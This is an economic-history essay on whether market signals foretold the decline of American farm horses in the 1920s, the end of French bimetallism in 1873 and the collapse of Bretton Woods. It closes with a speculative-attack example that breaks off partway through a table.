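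Other sources date the peak differently. A yearbook text reprinted as *1938* (2013) puts it in 1915, at 21.4 million, but it counts only horses, and the number of mules was still growing in the mid-1920s. *The Horse and Mule Outlook* (Frame, 1927), a circular for Missouri farmers, has horses and mules together peaking at 26.4 million in 1919. It uses original estimates, which the government later revised, and its figure for 1918 is almost the same. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) describes "a near all-time peak" of almost 26 million in 1920, but that is the first year in its table.

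The fall in numbers appears earliest in figures that include animals off the farm. The often quoted 1910 total of 27.5 million horses and mules includes those in cities and mines, and by 1920 the total had slipped to 27.4 million. Farm numbers rose over that decade, but the number of horses and mules off farms fell from 3.45 million to 2.13 million, and by 1925 it was about 380,000.

The loss of the city trade hurt breeders more than one would expect from those numbers. Frame notes that city horses had comparatively short lives, so owners had to replace them more often. If a city horse lasted half as long as a farm horse, the 3.45 million animals off farms in 1910 needed as many replacements each year as 6.9 million on farms.

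The off-farm market collapsed first and had the worst figures. Contemporaries had trouble following its decline because the census counted animals off farms only once in ten years. Frame estimated in 1927 that 1.7 million animals were still working off farms, more than four times the 1925 figure that Olmstead and Rhode take from a Department of Agriculture specialist.

### The price of a horse and the cost of raising one

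A farmer who needs another horse can buy a grown one or raise a foal. To compare the two, Olmstead and Rhode use the price-to-rearing-cost ratio, which is the market price of a grown horse divided by the cost of raising one. If raising a horse costs $100 and grown horses sell for $130, the ratio is 1.3 and breeding is profitable. If they sell for $80, the ratio is 0.8 and breeding loses money, so it is cheaper to buy a horse. Economists use the same ratio for factories and machines and call it Tobin's q, after the economist James Tobin.

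Olmstead and Rhode estimated the cost of raising a horse in every year from the 1910s to 1960. They started with a 1912 government survey that asked crop reporters to estimate the cost of raising a horse from birth to age three, pricing each item as they would for a neighbor. Olmstead and Rhode combined the answers with later prices for grain, hay, labor, land and credit, using two methods that gave slightly different series.

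Breeding followed the ratio closely. Both fell steeply in the early 1920s, recovered a little in the mid-1930s and fell again after the late 1930s. Two series that both drift downward can look related when they have nothing to do with each other, so Olmstead and Rhode tested the connection between yearly changes. With the first cost series, the result is

Δb(t) = c + 0.26·Δq(t) + 0.18·Δq(t−1) + 0.27·Δq(t−2) + 0.19·Δq(t−3)

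Here b is the logarithm of the breeding rate (colts under one year old as a share of all horses and mules), q is the logarithm of the price-to-rearing-cost ratio, t is the year, Δ is the change from the previous year, and c is a constant close to zero. If the price-to-cost ratio falls by 10 percent and stays there, the breeding rate falls by nearly 3 percent in the same year and by about 9 percent after three years. With the other cost series, the total fall is about 7 percent.

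The delay makes sense because horses take three or four years to reach working age. Changes in the ratio account for 62 percent of the variation in yearly changes in breeding with one data series and 44 percent with the other. Olmstead and Rhode also found no stable long-run relation between the levels of the ratio and the breeding rate, so a given ratio did not always go with the same breeding rate. The ratio helps predict whether breeding will rise or fall over the next few years, but it is much less useful for predicting how many horses there will eventually be.

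An observer in 1925 could have worked out a rough version from the cost survey, by then thirteen years old, and the yearly prices the government published for horses, hay, oats and farm labor.

### The signals in order of date

Horse prices fell before horse numbers did. In Frame's figures, a horse's purchasing power, meaning its price relative to other prices, peaked in 1911 at its highest level since before the Civil War and then declined. The dollar price fell slowly at first, from $146 in 1910 to $130 in 1915.

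About half the states required owners to register any stallion whose breeding services they sold, and the number of these licenses peaked about 1915. The country had about 129,000 stallions in 1920, against more than 8 million geldings, and a stallion sold for about five times as much as a gelding. Buyers paid the difference for the foals it might father, so a stallion's owner had a stronger reason than most farmers to think about demand several years ahead. Because registration cost very little in most states, a fall in licenses probably meant that owners were leaving the business. Olmstead and Rhode found that in six important breeding states, the number registered by the mid-1920s was typically less than a third of what it had been ten years before. USDA reported a fall of about 16 percent in 1922 alone across 22 states.

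The licenses peaked two years before the Fordson went on sale, so stallion owners can hardly have been reacting to it. They were more likely reacting to the fall in horse prices and to the cars and trucks that were already replacing driving horses and city horses. These early signals reflected demand for horses in general and gave no indication of what tractors would be able to do.

Breeding and prices then fell quickly. Frame's circular allows a comparison of births, prices and the number of animals, all in figures that a farmer could have had in 1927:

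| Year | Colts foaled per 1,000 horses and mules | Average price of a horse | Horses and mules on farms (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 87.7 | $146 | 24.0 |
| 1920 | 63.0 | $119 | 25.3 |
| 1921 | 58.4 | $92 | 24.7 |
| 1922 | 51.9 | $84 | 24.2 |
| 1923 | 45.3 | $82 | 23.6 |
| 1924 | 39.2 | $76 | 23.0 |
| 1925 | 36.5 | $78 | 22.3 |
| 1926 | 33.8 | not given | 21.6 |

Between 1920 and 1926 the foaling rate fell by 46 percent and the number of animals by 15 percent. After allowing for inflation, a grown horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915.

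Some decline in breeding could be expected even without engines, because American farmers stopped expanding their cropland around 1920 and a herd that has stopped growing needs fewer foals than a growing one. So the test is whether farmers were raising enough foals to replace the animals that died. The Southern Planter (1936), a farm magazine, printed a rule from the Horse and Mule Association of America that about 15 percent of the animals must be under two years old to keep numbers constant, or roughly 75 foals a year for every thousand animals. The rate was already below that in 1920. Frame reprinted a table of how long each state would take to replace its horses at the then-current rate. The national figure was 27.7 years, longer than horses live. The states that were raising enough colts had only about a tenth of the country's horses.

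Olmstead and Rhode estimate that the average age of horses and mules on farms therefore rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper item from about 1925, was already reporting that 43 percent of farm horses were at least ten years old and only 11 percent were under four. Age alone is an ambiguous sign, because the average tractor also got older, from about three years in the early 1920s to eight and a half in the mid-1930s. Tractors were new, so most were young at first, and their average age rose as their numbers built up.

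The clearest signal was the small share of new pulling power that came from horses. Except in the worst of the Depression, horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of the pulling power that farmers added each year from the mid-1920s, and tractors made up the rest. Yet only 7 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, while 84 percent had horses or mules. Animals still supplied 60 percent of the pulling power on farms in 1930.

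The same sequence appeared in Britain. *The agricultural output of England and Wales 1925* counts horses at work on farms separately from unbroken horses, most of which were too young to work. Between 1921 and 1925, the number at work fell by 6 percent and the number of unbroken horses fell by 40 percent.

### Warnings of a shortage

In the mid-1920s the Department of Agriculture published articles titled "Horse Production Falling Fast in US" and "Shortage of Work Animals in Sight". Its 1931 yearbook estimated that farmers needed to raise a million horse colts and 300,000 mule colts a year to maintain the number of animals, but were raising about half that.

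*The Agricultural Outlook for 1931* (1931), from the same department, turned this into a forecast. The number of horses and mules would fall from 25 million in 1920 to about 10 million by 1940 if births continued at their current rate. The department also calculated that so few mares and stallions were fit for breeding that even the largest possible number of foals over the next eight years could not keep the total from falling below 15 million. The actual number in 1940 was 14.5 million, according to Csorba, just under that limit. The main forecast was too low because breeding recovered in the 1930s.

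The 1931 forecast for 1940 was impressive, and it was possible because most of the horses of 1940 would have to come from animals already alive in 1931. It did not cover the 1940s and 1950s, when horse numbers fell by more than three quarters.

The warnings predicted a shortage. In August 1923, W. H. Peters, who ran animal husbandry at the University of Minnesota, told farmers in *The Colt as a Profitable Farm Product* (Peters, 1923) that it would pay to start raising colts again. In *Acute Shortage of Horses*, a newspaper report, he said that for two years fewer colts had been born than horses had died, and that an acute shortage would follow if this continued. Even the Department of Agriculture, in the same outlook that forecast the fall to 10 million, suggested that a shortage of mules might develop and that farmers who raised young mules would probably find a good market within four or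 five years.

Frame gave the fullest argument for this view. Horse prices had moved in a cycle of about 22 years since the 1860s. When horses are expensive, farmers breed more of them. The foals take about four years to reach working age, and farmers need another year or two to notice that there are too many. Prices then fall, and farmers stop breeding until horses become scarce and expensive again. Frame saw the low prices and few foals of the 1920s as the bottom of a normal cycle, made worse by a farm depression and motor vehicles. He concluded that a colt bred in 1927 would very probably sell for a good price once it was old enough to work.

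In the circular, Frame noted that the tractor's greatest handicap, its uselessness for cultivating corn, was about to disappear, and that some authorities expected a mechanical cotton picker. Frame accepted that motors had permanently replaced large numbers of horses, but expected trucks and tractors to reach a saturation point, after which the old cycle would start again around a lower number of horses. Frame did not believe that the horseless farm would come in the near future.

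In 1927 it was hard to tell a cycle from a permanent decline, because in both cases prices fall first, then births, then numbers. In a cycle, horses become expensive again once they are scarce, so the price peak of 1911 should have been followed by another around 1933, whereas if demand has gone, prices stay low however few horses remain. *1938* reports that by January 1939 the number of horses had halved from its peak, while the average horse was worth $84, against $106 in 1910–14. Prices had partly recovered in between, so the people who predicted a shortage were not entirely wrong. But a colt bred in 1927 would have reached working age around 1931, when the prices of all farm products had collapsed.

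The recovery gave a false sign that horse numbers would level off. *Work Horses Scarce*, a newspaper report from about 1935, noted that births had stopped falling in 1932 and risen in the next two years. It projected that the number of working animals would level off around 1936 if births kept rising at that rate. The average age of horses fell for a few years, but their number did not level off.

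Others were confident that draft animals would remain in use. *Book Review Mule South to Tractor South*, in Small Farmer's Journal, quotes a leading Southern farm journal's declaration that draft animals had not served humanity for thousands of years to disappear "at the order of any mere inventor". *Decrease in Work Horses and Mules Is Alarming*, another newspaper item, assures its readers that there will always be a demand for good horses. In *Four-Footed Servitors Still Valued on Farm*, from the early 1930s, the horse advocate Wayne Dinsmore says that about 17 million horses and mules were at work on farms in 1919 and not many fewer in 1932. That may well have been true, but the number of working animals was the least informative figure available because it was the last to change.

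### Two ways the signals misled

An earlier collapse in horse prices did not lead to a lasting decline in horse numbers. Olmstead and Rhode report that a fall in prices in the mid-1890s led to a marked drop in breeding. The government's yearly estimates, which USDA later collected, put the number of horses and mules on farms at 18.5 million in 1893 and only 15.8 million in 1899. Prices, births and numbers had all fallen within a few years, much as they did in the 1920s, but the number of horses on farms then grew for almost two more decades.

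The number of horses and mules on farms may hardly have fallen in the 1890s, although farmers bred fewer horses. The census counted 17.5 million in 1890 and 21.5 million in 1900, so the yearly estimates, which showed a fall, were several million too low by the end of the decade.

A low price-to-rearing-cost ratio meant that there were too many horses for current demand, but it could not show whether demand would return. Improvements in farm engines provided evidence about that. In the 1890s no engine could do more than a small part of a farm horse's work. By 1922 a tractor could do most of the field work on a grain farm and more than a third of it on a corn farm, and several companies soon had reason to build tractors that could do the rest. An observer who combined the breeding figures with a list of the jobs tractors still couldn't do, updated each year, would have had a better warning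 than either gave alone. Frame had both in 1927 but still expected tractors to stop taking over more of the horse's jobs.

The other misleading sign was the cost comparison. For decades, studies found little difference in cost between farming with horses and farming with a tractor. This seemed to show that horses could compete, but Olmstead and Rhode argue that the difference was small because horses were in decline.

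The number of horses can't change quickly, so when demand falls, the price falls until farmers are willing to keep the horses that exist. Suppose a team sells for $600 and costs $240 a year to feed and look after. If interest and lost value come to a fifth of its price each year, the team costs $360 a year in total, and a tractor that does the same work for $360 is no cheaper. Now an improvement cuts the tractor's cost to $300 a year, and the team's price drops to $300. Interest and lost value fall to $60 a year, so the team's total cost is also $300, and a new study comparing the two again finds no difference. But if it costs $500 to raise another team, nobody will raise one. Farmers keep using the horses they have, which still match the tractor on cost, but don't replace them when they die.

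Horses and mules ate the crops from about 93 million acres in 1915 and from 65 million in 1930. As their numbers fell, farmers used the land to grow other things, which pushed crop prices down and made the remaining horses cheaper to feed. Cheaper feed also lowers the cost of raising a foal, which should have raised the ratio of horse prices to rearing costs. The ratio fell anyway in the early 1920s because horse prices were falling faster than costs. The ratio is therefore a better guide than the cost comparison, which used the price of existing horses and left out the cost of producing the next one.

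The market also spread these effects to places with hardly any tractors. Horse prices across the country tended to move together, and Caterpillar's dealers in California took horses in part payment and shipped them to the South to reduce the local supply. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had already halved since 1920. Cheap animals gave southern farmers a good reason to put off buying a tractor just as designs suited to cotton were coming onto the market. In 1954, a third of the farms in those four states still had horses or mules and no tractor.

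## Why did the end of the fixed gold–silver ratio surprise markets in 1873?

Investors in silver had little warning that the fixed ratio would end. From 1803 the French mint coined both gold and silver at a fixed value ratio of 15.5 to 1, an arrangement called bimetallism. This kept their relative price worldwide close to that ratio for seventy years. In September 1873 France limited its silver coinage, and by the end of the decade silver had lost almost a fifth of its value against gold. Prices of bonds whose value depended on silver reflected little concern until more than a year after France acted.

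### How the mint held the world price

France's law of 1803 obliged the mint to pay 200 francs for a kilogram of silver and 3,100 francs for a kilogram of gold, according to the IMF. Anyone could bring metal to the mint, and people could settle their debts in gold or silver coin. So a trader could profit whenever a metal's mint and market prices differed by more than the cost of moving it.

Suppose silver becomes slightly cheap, so that a kilogram of gold buys 16 kilograms of silver in London.

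1. A trader sells one kilogram of gold in London for 16 kilograms of silver.
2. The trader ships the silver to Paris, where the mint turns it into 3,200 francs in silver coins.
3. The trader swaps 3,100 francs of these for gold coins, which contain one kilogram of gold, and ships the gold back to London.
4. That leaves 100 francs, about 3 percent, to cover minting, freight, insurance and profit.

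Each round of the trade takes 16 kilograms of silver off the London market and adds a kilogram of gold, which raises the price of silver and lowers the price of gold. If costs total 1 percent, or 31 francs, the trade stops being profitable once a kilogram of gold buys only about 15.65 kilograms of silver. The trade runs in reverse when gold is cheap. At 15.2 to 1, a trader melts 3,040 francs of silver coins, buys a kilogram of gold with the metal, and gets 3,100 francs for it at the mint.

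These costs let the market ratio move within what Flandreau (2002), in *Water Seeks a Level*, calls a "bimetallic band". *Modern monetary systems*, an older study, puts the effective French ratio, including minting charges, at 15.59 and later 15.58. Yearly averages in London stayed between about 15.2 and 16 from 1820 to 1872, within roughly 3 percent of the legal ratio.

The gold–silver ratio could stay stable because the mix of coins in France changed instead. After the gold discoveries in California in 1848 and Australia in 1851, world gold production rose about fivefold, and prominent economists such as Michel Chevalier predicted that gold would lose much of its value. Adolf Soetbeer, a scholar from Hamburg, replied in 1852 that this was nearly impossible while the French were still replacing silver coins with gold. He was right, as gold rose from less than 30 percent of French coin around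 1850 to more than 85 percent in the mid-1860s while its price hardly moved.

The French offer also kept the exchange rate between Britain, which used gold, and most German states, which used silver, nearly fixed. This depended on France having both kinds of coin. If one metal completely drove out the other, traders would have none of the second metal left to withdraw, and the ratio would be free to move.

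### From the gold rush to the closing of the mint

By the early 1860s silver coins were scarce in Paris and Brussels, which made it hard to pay wages. France, Belgium, Italy and Switzerland agreed on common small coins and became known as the Latin Union. In 1867 an international conference in Paris recommended a world currency based on gold. France did not follow the recommendation because the French still held a good deal of silver, which would lose value once France stopped coining it.

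German merchants worried that gold would soon displace the last French silver, leaving Germany's silver currencies to float against those of Britain, France and the United States. In 1868 an assembly of German chambers of commerce voted 75 to 37 for a currency based on gold alone. But Germany needed a buyer for its old silver coins, and only the French mint would take so many at a fixed price. Ludwig Bamberger, a banker and politician, later remarked that the difficulty had always been disposing of the silver, not finding the gold.

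Germany's victory in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 removed this obstacle for a time. France owed an indemnity of more than 20 percent of its yearly output, and German troops would stay until it paid. Wiegand (2019), in *Destabilizing the Global Monetary System*, points out that France could pay partly in silver coins, so reducing their value would have made the debt harder to pay. The Berlin mint stopped coining silver in July 1871, a law of December 1871 authorized gold coins, and parliament adopted the gold standard in July 1873.

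France borrowed heavily and paid the last installment of its war indemnity to Germany on September 5, 1873, eighteen months early. The next day it limited silver coinage to 280,000 francs, or 1,400 kilograms of metal, a day. In November it cut the limit to 150,000 francs. Once the mint reached the daily limit, anyone with more silver to coin had to wait or accept the market price, so the mint no longer guaranteed a minimum price for silver.

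The other members of the Latin Union accepted limits on silver coinage in 1874. The Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries moved from silver toward gold, and the United States, which had used paper money since the Civil War, had already passed a law for a gold dollar that took effect in 1879. A French law of August 5, 1876 ended silver coinage entirely.

### What investors in Indian bonds expected

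The government of India had borrowed in both metals. Some of its bonds paid in British pounds, which were gold, and others in rupees, which were silver. Both kinds had the same borrower and the same British backing, and India went on coining silver freely until 1893. Flandreau and Oosterlinck (2012), in *Was the emergence of the international gold standard expected?*, used the difference in yield, the yearly return a buyer gets by holding a bond to the end, to measure how far investors expected silver to fall. In simplified form:

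rupee yield − sterling yield = compensation for the expected fall of silver + compensation for rupee bonds being harder to sell

If the sterling bond yields 4 percent and the rupee bond 5.5 percent, the rupee bond is the better investment unless silver loses about 1.5 percent a year against gold.

The working-paper version, Flandreau and Oosterlinck (2011), tracks the yield gap quarterly from 1860 to 1889, using London Stock Exchange prices. The gap averaged 0.19 percentage points from 1860 to 1874 and 1.53 points from 1875 to 1889. A fall of about 4 percent in the price of silver over twenty years would have cancelled the extra yield at the earlier average, compared with about a quarter at the later one.

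The gap did not jump when Germany chose gold in 1871. A statistical test on ten-year stretches of data found the strongest evidence of a break around the third quarter of 1873, while a second test on a shorter stretch dated it to the last quarter of 1874. Flandreau and Oosterlinck conclude that investors trusted the ratio until France took them by surprise, and that markets had not expected the gold standard.

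If the later date is right, investors took over a year to recognize the break. They had reasons to wait. In the 1850s Belgium and Switzerland had temporarily stopped coining gold to keep the new gold out, and bimetallism had survived. In January 1874 the French finance minister told his delegates to a Latin Union conference that the limits on silver coinage were "a purely prudential measure" and did not foreshadow a change of system. After 1874 the gap widened gradually as more countries left silver and international conferences failed to rescue it.

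The yield gap is an imperfect measure of how much investors feared a fall in silver. London investors held less than a quarter of the rupee debt, and trading was thin, especially before 1864. If buyers wanted extra yield because rupee bonds were hard to sell, they feared a fall in silver even less than the 0.19-point gap suggests. The evidence that people saw the bonds as a bet on silver also dates from after silver had begun to fall. It includes an 1884 article in *The Economist*, an 1890 pamphlet by the currency trader Ottomar Haupt and the economist Irving Fisher's work from 1896.

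Investors could also have thought a collapse possible despite the small gap, since a one-in-ten chance that silver would lose two-fifths of its value gives the same expected loss of 4 percent. Better evidence of their confidence is that they did not raise the price of this risk when Germany, one of the largest users of silver, announced that it was giving it up. Flandreau and Oosterlinck find a slight upward trend before 1874, but it is much weaker than the trend afterwards.

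### Could bimetallism have survived?

Investors may have been right to trust the ratio in 1871. Flandreau (1996) argues in *The French Crime of 1873* that bimetallism might have survived and that political events ended it. The argument rests on a model of how the world's gold and silver are distributed among countries.

Let g be gold's share of the world's monetary metal, with gold valued at 15.5 times its weight in silver. Countries on the gold standard need a share m_G of all the metal, and countries on silver need a share m_S. France and its bimetallic neighbors hold the rest. They keep both kinds of coin only if

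m_G < g < 1 − m_S

Using data for 1850 to 1870, Flandreau estimated that gold-standard countries held 37 percent of the world's monetary gold and silver by value and silver-standard countries held 39 percent, which leaves 24 percent for the bimetallic countries. If gold made up 58 percent of the world total, the gold-standard countries would take 37 points of it and leave 21 for France and its neighbors. Gold would then be about 87 percent of the bimetallic countries' coin, which is close to the real figure for the late 1860s.

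Germany used about 31 percent as much coin as the bimetallic countries did. If it switches from silver to gold, m_G rises by 0.31 × 0.24, to about 0.44. That leaves France and its neighbors with about 0.14 in gold out of 0.24, or 56 percent. They have lost a lot of gold to Germany and taken in German silver, but they still have both metals, so the ratio holds.

Meissner (2015), in *The Limits of Bimetallism*, agrees that the system could probably have survived, though narrowly, if Germany alone had switched to gold. But other countries followed Germany, and Meissner calculates that if France had gone back to coining silver freely, their combined demand would have drained it of gold by 1875. The American return to gold in 1879 would have made things worse.

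The two results differ mainly because Meissner and Flandreau use different estimates of the world's gold and silver. Flandreau's estimates imply that in 1873 the world's gold was worth 1.3 times its silver at the French ratio, while the other historical estimates Meissner uses give 0.77. With 0.77, the formula gives g of about 0.43, and France would have had only about 27 percent of its coin in gold before Germany's change. Meissner notes that with Flandreau's figure bimetallism would have lasted through 1885, even with the United States on gold.

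Wiegand (2022), in *Pictures of a Revolution*, objects that Flandreau's shares of 0.37 and 0.39 came from a calculation that also implied his figures for the metal stocks, so anyone who changes the stocks has to estimate the shares again. Meissner changed the stocks but kept the shares, and acknowledged that this might change the conclusion. This combination implies that France had almost no gold coin in the late 1860s, when gold was nearly 90 percent of its coin. This seems a decisive objection to the 1875 date. When Wiegand recalculated with all the changes, the gold share of French coin fell from 87 percent to 56 after Germany's move, 49 after the Dutch move and 37 after the American one.

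So France could have kept the ratio through the 1870s on its own, but it is more doubtful that it could have done so for much longer. Mines in the American West were producing more and more silver, and in Wiegand's simulation gold would have made up less than a quarter of French coin by 1889. France would have been using mostly silver while Britain, Germany and the United States used gold. Wiegand warns against taking figures so far from the 1850–70 data literally, partly because a guaranteed high price might have led miners to produce even more silver. The simulation also can't be used to estimate how much silver French governments would have tolerated.

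### Why Germany and France each gave up silver

In Wiegand's account, both governments had reasons to leave, even though keeping bimetallism together would have spared them heavy costs. Germany had to choose first, without knowing what France would do once it had paid the indemnity:

| Germany's choice | If France goes on coining both metals | If France stops coining silver |
|---|---|---|
| Both metals | Exchange rates stay fixed, and Germany keeps its silver coins in use | Germany is too small to hold the ratio, loses its gold and is left with a floating silver currency |
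| Gold only | Exchange rates stay fixed, and France absorbs Germany's silver | Germany shares a gold standard with Britain and France, but sells its old silver at a loss |

Gold was the safer choice for Germany because it kept the country tied to its main trading partners whatever France did. Joint bimetallism required Germany and France to trust each other just after they had fought a war.

Once France had paid its war indemnity, it had to decide whether to keep buying silver. Silver made up about 17 percent of French coin at the end of 1873, and buying Germany's silver would have raised that to about 47 percent. Abandoning silver later would then have cost France far more, whereas in 1873 most of the loss fell on Germany, which had sold little of its stock. The economist François Velde suggested in 2002 that France got out early for this sort of reason. Flandreau instead suspected a wish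 to hurt Germany, since ending bimetallism also damaged France. Wiegand calls the financial explanation speculative without evidence from the archives. Both motives could have played a part, but observers could have calculated only the financial one beforehand.

### What a forecaster could have used

France's limit on silver coinage was a political cause of the break. Figures on mining and coinage could not have predicted it, and the most natural way to use them gave a misleading warning. Wiegand projected gold and silver production using only the data available in the late 1860s. In most of these projections, gold would have driven the last silver out of France within twelve to fifteen years. Instead, the threat to the system came from a glut of silver a few years later, which hardly anyone at the 1867 conference expected. Fear that France would have too little silver was one of Germany's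 main reasons for changing its currency, which set off the events that ended bimetallism.

A better approach was to ask who kept the ratio in place and how much they would lose by stopping. France held about 90 percent of the coin in the bimetallic countries, so its government alone could end the system. Its loss from leaving depended on how much silver its people and banks held, and silver's share of their holdings had fallen from about 70 percent in 1850 to 14 percent in 1866. The inflow of gold showed that the system was working, but it also greatly reduced France's loss from abandoning it. Contemporaries didn't have these percentages, but they could see silver coins disappearing from use.

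In 1869 John Prince Smith, the head of the German economists' association, publicly predicted that if Germany offered its silver for sale, France would probably, "at the first indication of such a step, have to abolish bimetallism". Germany met that condition in 1871, when it began its monetary reform. France was not free to act until it had paid its indemnity to Germany, so the payment schedule gave a rough date for the change. The last payment was due in March 1875, but large French loans in 1871 and 1872 made an earlier one possible. Even the German government misjudged the timing. Rudolf Delbrück, who ran its monetary policy, told parliament in late 1873 that it would have acted differently had it known six months earlier that France would pay that year.

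Prince Smith's reasoning did not make the outcome certain, because France could keep buying silver and had absorbed a larger shift between the metals in the 1850s. But acting on it would have cost little. An investor who exchanged rupee bonds for sterling ones when the Berlin mint stopped coining silver in July 1871 would have waited more than three years for bond prices to reflect that reasoning. At the average yield gap of the time, the lost interest would have been less than 1 percent of the investment.

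## How could the collapse of Bretton Woods be predicted but not dated?

The governments that designed the Bretton Woods system in 1944 gave the United States a role like the one the French mint had played for gold and silver. The US Treasury would sell gold to foreign central banks at 35 dollars an ounce. Other members would fix their currencies to the dollar and buy or sell dollars to hold the rate. They could change the rate if their payments were badly out of balance, and could restrict capital flows across their borders. *Persistence in a Changing World* (Monnet, 2026) points out that only the United States had to exchange its currency for gold. The system came into full operation at the end of 1958 and broke down between 1971 and 1973.

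Garber (1993), in *The Collapse of the Bretton Woods Fixed Exchange Rate System*, calls the collapse "one of the most accurately and generally predicted of major economic events", but adds that hindsight makes events look inevitable and makes analysts who happened to be right look like great prophets. The predictions also lacked a date. In 1965, the French economist Jacques Rueff warned that the United States would "some day" run out of means to pay foreigners and would have to embargo gold and restrict imports. It did both in August 1971.

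### Triffin's dilemma

The economist Robert Triffin gave the most influential warning, in testimony to Congress in 1959 and in *Gold and the Dollar Crisis* in 1960. He began with the reserves that central banks keep to pay for imports when exports fall short. As trade grew, countries wanted more reserves. Gold mines could not supply enough gold, because its official price had stayed at 35 dollars an ounce while other prices had risen, which made mining less profitable. Central banks filled the gap with dollars.

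The United States supplied those dollars by lending and investing abroad more than it earned from trade. Foreigners' claims on the United States therefore grew every year, while the gold behind them did not. Triffin saw two ways this could go:

- If the United States stopped the outflow, other countries would run short of reserves. They would restrict credit and imports to protect what they had, and prices and output would fall around the world.
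- If the outflow continued, claims would exceed the gold stock, and central banks would hurry to convert their dollars before the gold ran out. The United States would raise interest rates to stop them, and depression would follow by this route instead.

This is Triffin's dilemma. It had a precedent in 1931, when central banks exchanged their sterling and then their dollars for gold and the monetary system of the 1920s collapsed. Triffin proposed, as a remedy, an international reserve money that no single country would issue.

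Central banks kept adding to their gold reserves out of habit, although dollars earned interest and gold did not. Monnet reports that when a country's banknotes in circulation grew, its gold reserves typically grew by 30 to 40 percent as much. This was about the same as under the gold standard, even though the Bretton Woods agreement did not require it.

### The ratio that observers followed

Following Triffin's argument, anyone could track the ratio of the value of US gold to the dollar claims that foreigners held. When the ratio was below one, the United States could not redeem all those claims in gold. Bordo and McCauley (2017), in *Triffin*, show that the date when it fell below one depends on whose claims one counts. Bordo (2017), in *The Operation and Demise of the Bretton Woods System*, and Bordo, Monnet and Naef (2017), in *The Gold Pool (1961-1968) and the Fall of the Bretton Woods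 System*, give slightly different years for two versions of the ratio.

| Claims counted | Year they passed the US gold stock | Years before August 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| All foreign holders | 1958 or 1959 | 12 to 13 |
| Foreign central banks, including their dollar deposits outside the United States | 1962 | 9 |
| Foreign central banks, claims on the United States only | 1964 or 1966 | 5 to 7 |

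Nobody could have calculated the middle row in 1962. The Bank for International Settlements, a Basel bank that serves central banks, first estimated the dollar deposits outside the United States in 1964. It put them at 4.45 billion dollars for September 1963 and soon raised the figure to 6.94 billion. Central banks held about half of them. Triffin did not add these deposits to the calculation until 1978. The ratio also left out Americans' own bank balances, which were far larger than the gold stock. US law barred Americans from owning gold, but they could have joined a run by moving money abroad.

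A ratio of gold to liabilities below one did not have to bring a run. Before 1914 the Bank of England held gold worth less than 5 percent of its liabilities, and Bordo and McCauley find that Britain's position in 1900 was no stronger than America's in the 1960s. Yet sterling stayed convertible into gold until the First World War. Holders trusted Britain to protect convertibility even at the expense of jobs at home, and many of the people who would have lost their jobs could not vote.

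### From the Gold Pool to floating currencies

The first scare came in October 1960, when the London price of gold rose to about 40 dollars an ounce. Buyers feared that John F. Kennedy would pursue inflationary policies if he won the presidential election. Kennedy's officials took Triffin's warning seriously and built several defenses. The most ambitious was the Gold Pool of November 1961, in which eight central banks agreed to sell gold in London to keep the price below about 35.20 dollars. Above that level, a central bank could buy gold from the US Treasury, ship it to London and sell it at a profit. The United States contributed half the gold. For several years the Pool bought more than it sold, and by the end of 1965 it had a surplus of about 1.4 billion dollars.

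France was buying gold directly from the US Treasury. The US gold stock fell by $3.3 billion between early 1962 and autumn 1966, and Garber attributes $2.8 billion of that to French purchases. President Charles de Gaulle, who objected to a system that let the United States pay its bills in its own currency, made the purchases a public policy in February 1965.

The decisive shock was Britain's devaluation of sterling from 2.80 to 2.40 dollars on November 18, 1967. Sterling was the second reserve currency, with about a quarter of the world's foreign exchange reserves. Its devaluation nominally strengthened the dollar, but it also suggested that the dollar could be devalued too, so speculators bought gold. The Bank of England's dealers, who traded for the Pool, recorded losses of 64 million dollars in October and 387 million in November. Their records total only about 1.3 billion for November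 to March, while Garber's figure for the whole run is 3 billion, including 400 million on March 14, 1968 alone. The records are therefore a better guide to the timing of the losses than to their total.

The Pool closed that week. From then on, central banks traded gold with one another at 35 dollars an ounce and let the market set the private price. US gold reserves had fallen from 17.4 billion dollars in March 1961 to 12.0 billion at the end of 1967 and 10.7 billion at the end of March 1968.

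Garber blames French demand for gold for the drain on the system, while Bordo and colleagues call France's role minor. They are mostly describing different years. France accounts for most of the drain up to 1966. By 1967 it had stopped converting dollars, and the Pool's sales to private buyers in London account for about three-quarters of the fall in US gold in the last quarter of that year. Central banks made no run on the Treasury in those months, though an observer following Triffin's argument would have expected one.

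After March 1968 the pressure moved to currencies. People who expected the German mark to rise sold dollars for marks, and the German central bank had to create marks to buy those dollars. The US payments deficit, which measures how fast dollars were building up abroad, was 9 billion dollars in 1970 and had reached 30 billion by August 1971. Germany took in 3 billion dollars in April 1971 and let the mark float on May 5. In early August, France and Britain indicated that they intended to convert dollars into gold.

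On August 15, 1971, President Nixon ended the sale of gold to foreign central banks. He also imposed a 10 percent surcharge on imports and 90 days of wage and price controls, according to the State Department's history. He ordered the Treasury secretary "to suspend temporarily" the dollar's convertibility, according to the text printed in *The end of Bretton Woods*, but the suspension was permanent. In December the main industrial countries agreed on new exchange rates and a gold price of 38 dollars, though the United States no longer sold gold at any price. A second devaluation in February 1973 raised the official price to 42.22 dollars. The next month the major currencies began to float.

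### Why a falling reserve ends in a run

In 1979 the economist Paul Krugman published a theory of how such pegs end, drawing on work by Stephen Salant and Dale Henderson about government gold sales. It explains why a slow, visible decline can end in a one-day run, which economists call a speculative attack. The example below uses invented numbers and a simple version of the theory that Robert Flood and Peter Garber developed in the 1980s.

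A country pegs its currency, the crown, at one dollar. The public holds 100 million crowns. The central bank issued 60 million of them in exchange for dollars, which it keeps as reserves, and lent the other 40 million to the government. Each year the government borrows another 5 million newly created crowns. Nobody wants to hold more crowns than before, so people exchange the extra 5 million for dollars. Reserves fall by 5 million dollars a year, so they would seem to last twelve years.

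But people can see what will happen once the peg is gone. The government will still be creating 5 million crowns a year, so the crown will steadily lose value, and people will want to hold fewer of them. Suppose that they would then want 20 million fewer at any given exchange rate. If holders run and take all the remaining dollars, the exchange rate settles where people are willing to hold the crowns that are left:

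price of a dollar in crowns = (crowns left + 20 million) / 100 million

| Year | Reserves (millions of dollars) | Crowns left after a run (millions) | Price of a dollar after a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 25 | 75 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 20 | 80 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 15 | 85 | 1.05 |
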